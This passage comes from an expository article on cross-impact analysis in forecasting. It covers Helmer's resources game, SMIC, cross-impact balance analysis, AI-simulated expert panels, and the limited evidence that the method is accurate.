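Random order therefore roughly halves the apparent effect of a policy. If the experts meant that computer research would lower the chance of declining returns to 0.05 whenever it arrived within the forecast period, then 0.13 is wrong. Deciding computer research first would fix this, and would suit a test of a policy already in force.

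If they meant that computer research would have this effect only if it came first, then some reduction is right, but one half is a guess. Suppose they thought computer research had an 80 percent chance of coming before the question of declining returns was settled. The probability of declining returns would then be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

Researchers recognized early that the order of events needed separate treatment. Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972) offered a calculus for events that depend on their sequence. Turoff and Bañuls's *Major Extension to Cross-Impact Analysis* (2011) added separate event types for initial conditions and for outcomes.

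### The number of judgments

Asking experts about the order of events as well would add to an already long task. At one estimate a minute, they would need an hour and a half to give the 90 conditional probabilities for 10 events, and 26 hours to give the 1,560 for 40 events.

Even a complete and coherent matrix leaves out effects that involve three or more events. Suppose a government will fund either exactly two of three projects or none, with a probability of 0.25 for each of the three possible pairs and 0.25 for none. Each project then has a probability of 0.50. If one project goes ahead, each of the others still has a probability of 0.50, so the matrix contains no cross-impacts. The program would treat the projects as independent and produce a result in which all three are funded in one play out of eight, though this can never happen.

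With the same matrix, the true chance that all three events will occur could be anything from 0 to 25 percent. Jackson and Lawton proposed replacing the Monte Carlo method with calculated bounds of this kind on the chance that several events all occur or all fail to occur. The bounds show that information is missing, but a planner may find a range that wide of little use.

Dalkey concluded that useful scenario probabilities would require either estimates of these higher-order effects or a more logical assumption about them. Estimating the probability of each event given every possible pair of others would take 360 judgments for 10 events and 29,640 for 40.

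## Later use in scenarios and technology forecasting

Helmer went back to games while other researchers worked on the probabilities. He published a paper on cross-impact gaming in 1972 and developed the idea most fully in *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources* (1978), written for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research center near Vienna. In this version, several players act on a simulated world over fifty years, and the matrix contains trends as well as events.

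### Helmer's model of global resources

Helmer was responding to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues. In their computer model, unchecked growth in population and industry led to collapse during the twenty-first century. Helmer welcomed the warning but objected that the model was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same future. He thought a more serious fault was that it linked trends only to other trends and left out events. He found it inconceivable that governments would do nothing while food, energy and minerals ran short, and he wanted a model in which they could react.

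His own model runs from 1977 to 2027 in ten "scenes" of five years each. Its nine events are all technological and include the first large fusion power plant, a cheap way to store electricity and a breakthrough in mineral extraction. The eleven trends include the five main trends from *The Limits to Growth* (population, food per person, pollution, raw materials and industrial output) and others such as energy production and quality of life. The players are the United Nations, the United States and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Each has a budget for every scene and can spend it on actions such as a pollution treaty, a research program or, in OPEC's case, an oil embargo.

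A scene without any player actions goes as follows:

1. The computer draws random numbers to decide which events occur.
2. It compares each trend with the value that the forecasters expected.
3. It uses the matrix to adjust the event probabilities and trend values for the next scene. An event has an effect by occurring or failing to occur, and a trend generally has an effect in proportion to its departure from the expected value.
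4. It adds a random deviation to each trend, to represent influences from outside the model. If the forecast for world population is 5.6 billion, for example, half of the draws fall within 0.05 billion of that figure.

Cross-impacts take effect only in later scenes, so the model doesn't need the random order that weakened Gordon's policy tests. The drawback is that events in the same scene can't affect one another, so a breakthrough in the first year of a scene changes nothing else until the next scene begins.

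Helmer first made a basic run, in which events could occur but the players did nothing. To imitate *The Limits to Growth*, he then set the probability of every event to zero. Finally, he kept those zero probabilities but let the United Nations and the United States act during the first twenty years. The table shows where three of the trends ended up.

| Trend | Level in 1977 | Basic run, 2027 | No events, 2027 | No events at the start, but with interventions, 2027 |
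|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution (scale of 0 to 100) | 25 | 12 | 23 | 22 |
| Raw materials (known usable reserves) | 100 | 148 | 79 | 130 |
| Energy production | 100 | 345 | 234 | 278 |

The interventions recovered most of the lost raw materials because American research programs made some events possible again. The programs led to a breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and to three breakthroughs in mineral extraction. Helmer wrote that the interventions markedly improved all the indicators, but this overstates their effect on pollution. Peak pollution fell from 50 to 44, but by 2027 pollution was only one point lower than without the interventions. The players had agreed on a pollution treaty but had not funded cleanup research.

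Another run shows how effects spread through the matrix. An OPEC embargo in the first scene cuts energy production in the second from 113 to 104. Farmland becomes less productive, food becomes scarcer and the population grows less. Lower population pressure weakens efforts to develop fusion, and a fusion plant that opened in the ninth scene of the basic run never appears. Energy production ends at 331 instead of 345. If the United States responds to the embargo with a law against wasting energy and more research on breeder reactors, production ends at 349.

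Helmer started these runs from the same random numbers so that chance would affect them equally, but each result still comes from a single run. The fusion plant may have been lost only because the embargo slightly lowered its probability and one random number happened to fall within that small difference. If the embargo lowered the chance of fusion in that scene by 2 percentage points, it would prevent the plant in about 2 runs out of 100.

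Helmer said he had included the numbers "strictly for illustrative purposes" and that they were realistic only in order of magnitude. He accepted that the results depended on the inputs but thought better inputs were unlikely to change them by an order of magnitude. That is a weak defense, since even the raw materials figures of 148 and 79 differ by less than a factor of two. The model demonstrates a technique and should not be read as a forecast. Its basic run gave a population of 6.2 billion in 2027, but the real population passed 8 billion in 2022.

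### KSIM and SMIC

Julius Kane's KSIM, published in 1972, replaced events with trends. Gordon explains that Kane expressed every variable as a percentage of its maximum and used the cross-impacts to adjust all the variables in each time interval. A planner could therefore compare car ownership, air quality and bus service on one scale, even though their units differ. Bonnicksen, at Texas A&M University, later used Kane's approach in workshops where opposing groups explored policy options. But KSIM has the weakness that Helmer saw in *The Limits to Growth*, because a model made only of trends has no natural way to represent events such as an embargo or an invention. John Stover avoided this weakness in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy by combining a conventional model of trends with cross-impacts among events.

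SMIC, a French method from 1974, still used a set of events but had a different questionnaire. Experts estimate each event's initial probability, its probability if each other event occurs, and its probability if each other event does not occur. Five events require 45 estimates. Analysts then use the answers to form scenarios, and there are only 32 possible scenarios for five events.

If experts directly estimate an event's probability given that another event does not occur, the program doesn't have to calculate it, but the experts have another way to contradict themselves. In the earlier tunneling example, the two conditional estimates for the trains implied an overall probability of 0.54. An expert who also estimates the overall probability as 0.50 has to change at least one of the estimates.

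Gordon credits SMIC to Duperrin and Gabus, but Schindler credits it to Duperrin and Michel Godet. Schindler is almost certainly right, because Duperrin and Godet wrote the 1975 article in *Futures* that presented the method. Gabus worked on a different cross-impact method, EXPLOR-SIM, at the Battelle Institute in Geneva, which may explain the confusion.

### Uses in government and industry

In 1974 the French consulting firm SEMA used cross-impact analysis to study events that might affect air traffic in Paris up to 1990 for the Paris Airport Authority. Three years later SEMA took part in a similar study of nuclear power. At the CIA, Frank Moritz applied the method to the future of Rhodesia, then under white minority rule, and published the analysis in a 1978 book on the agency's quantitative methods.

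Gordon's survey includes findings from two later studies. Schuler and colleagues (1991) examined Canada's softwood lumber industry, where log quality was declining. They modeled Canada and the United States competing for one market, and compared three investment strategies under six sets of outside conditions. The best strategy for Canadian firms was to invest in both better processing and new products. Vickers (1992) described an experiment at Battelle in which panelists from Geneva and Frankfurt considered the European car industry up to 2000, using a computer system that combined Delphi with cross-impact analysis. The panelists quickly came to understand some of the issues that might affect the industry.

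The lumber study compared strategies inside a model, and the car experiment examined how people learned and communicated. Both produced useful findings, but neither tested a forecast.

### Cross-impact balances

In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis, a version of the method that uses no probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) cites the complaint that expert judgments are too soft a basis for complex calculations. Weimer-Jehle's version requires less of the experts. The analyst chooses factors and gives each one a few possible states, such as "high" and "low". Experts then score how far each state of one factor favors or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3.

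A scenario here is a choice of one state for every factor. It is consistent if no factor has another state that the rest of the scenario favors more strongly. In an invented example, the two factors are public transport and car use in a city:

| If the city has | Good transport | Poor transport | Low car use | High car use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good transport | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Poor transport | – | – | −2 | +2 |
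| Low car use | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| High car use | −1 | +1 | – | – |

The scenario with good transport and low car use is consistent because each state favors the other. Good transport gives low car use a score of +2 and high car use −2. Low car use brings in more passengers, so it gives good transport +1 and poor transport −1. Poor transport with high car use is also consistent, for the opposite reasons. The other two combinations are inconsistent. If transport is good and car use is high, for example, each factor pushes the other toward a different state.

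With more factors, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from all the others. If C_ij(k, l) is the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and z_i is the state of factor i in the scenario, the condition for every factor j and every alternative state l is:

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

Requiring consistency can eliminate most scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, five people who influence one another can each approve of a proposal, reject it or be indifferent. Of the 243 combinations, only two are consistent.

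The scores do not have to obey the product rule, so experts can say that one factor encourages a second while the second discourages the first. But such a loop can leave no consistent scenario. If heavy traffic makes voters demand better public transport, and they lose interest once the roads clear, the signs in the last two rows of the table are reversed. Good public transport then leads to low car use, which leads to poor public transport, then to high car use, and then back to good public transport, so none of the four scenarios is consistent. Gordon's chemical-industry example contains the same kind of loop.

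A city might go around in such a circle, so the failure can be informative, but it is a problem for a planner who wants a list of possible end states. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, cites a related criticism by Salo and colleagues, who pointed out that consistency rules of this kind may admit very few scenarios or none. They also objected that methods without probabilities cannot guarantee cautious estimates of risk. An unlikely but possible disaster may be inconsistent with the scores and so drop out of the analysis. A consistent scenario is also not necessarily a likely one, because the scores do not show how often it would occur.

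### AI as a subject and as a panel

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, proposed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks) borrow methods from older safety-critical industries, and reviewed ten techniques, including cross-impact analysis. A company planning its strategy could list events such as rivals' new models, funding rounds and the founding of new competitors, then test how releasing its own model would change their probabilities. Koessler and Schuett preferred probabilities to scores. They "strongly recommended" that companies use Delphi but only "encouraged" them to use cross-impact analysis. A full study could take months, and Monte Carlo results tend to draw attention to the most likely scenarios, even when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

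They cite *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) as an existing application. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of different developments in AI. As Koessler and Schuett summarize the results, the possible futures fell into four clusters:

- slow progress and widely spread technology, in a world of protectionist and isolated nations;
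- moderate progress, with power passing from states to the leading AI companies;
- moderate progress, with many systems of low capability spread through the economy;
- fast, centralized progress that begins in a non-Western country.

Each cluster had its own risks. The experts were especially uncertain about powerful AI agents, and their answers showed increased concern about systems that fail to follow human intentions or seek influence.

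More recently, Ross and Ross (2026) replaced the experts with AI. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, they used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international setting. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for each item.

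The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow more than 14 million scenarios. Scoring the effect of each state on every state of the other factors takes 1,890 judgments, or over 31 hours at one a minute. The model also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then made 10,000 runs from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. In each run the computer varied the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence was low, and added further shocks.

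The share of runs with emissions in line with net zero increased over time. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry and environmental groups, compared four of the resulting pathways and picked one. In that pathway, Germany reaches net zero with only a limited role for hydrogen, and climate policy does not become strict until 2045. The choice is weak evidence about Germany's prospects, because the panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reached net zero by 2050. The late change in policy came from a random transition that the first panel had allowed for, so it is not a finding about politics either.

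Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the argument for any score. They report no comparison with a human panel, which matters because one model plays all five specialists. In a Delphi survey, agreement among people who answered separately is some evidence that they are right, but five characters played by one model may agree because they share its errors. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. This would reduce the problem but not remove it if the models had learned from similar text.

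In the follow-up study, Ross used the same data to separate the effects of a sudden shock, a different set of assumptions, and uncertainty about the scores. He warned against treating the results as validated projections. He noted that the share of runs ending in a given state describes what the program did, not the probability of that state.

Some researchers have compared panels of language models with human panels, though on Delphi estimates rather than cross-impacts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of five simulated experts who answered in two rounds. The study compared panels run on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 with 14 human experts on a scenario about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The human estimates came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Both model panels put the size of the ransom below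 the baseline from before language models. Close agreement with the human experts would not show that either group was right.

### Evidence of accuracy

Cross-impact analysis assumes that, at least in some applications, people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. Gordon called this assumption "unproved" in 1994. Nearly thirty years later, Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that the method was accurate but no empirical studies of its accuracy. One of those arguments is that making forecasts consistent with one another might improve them, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

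Delphi has a slightly better record. Koessler and Schuett cite research showing that for short-term forecasts and known quantities it usually does better than unstructured group discussion or the average of individual judgments. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a thirty-year exercise on the American mental health profession. The participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments would occur. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one panel in one profession and doesn't show whether adding a cross-impact matrix would have helped.

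In a direct test of cross-impact analysis, the same experts would forecast the same events with and without a matrix, and researchers would later compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. The test would work best if the experts estimated each event's probability for the matrix without considering the other events. If they gave overall probabilities, which already take the other events into account, researchers could compare only the forecasts of combinations of events.

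Testing the conditional probabilities takes even longer, since the probability of one event given another can be checked only if the other event happens. In a matrix of ten events, each with a 20 percent chance, about two will occur. The results can therefore test only those two rows, or about 18 of the 90 conditional probabilities, with a single yes or no for each. If an expert says that one event raises the chance of another from 50 to 75 percent, either outcome is compatible with the estimate, and it would take dozens of similar cases to tell whether 75 percent was more accurate than 50.
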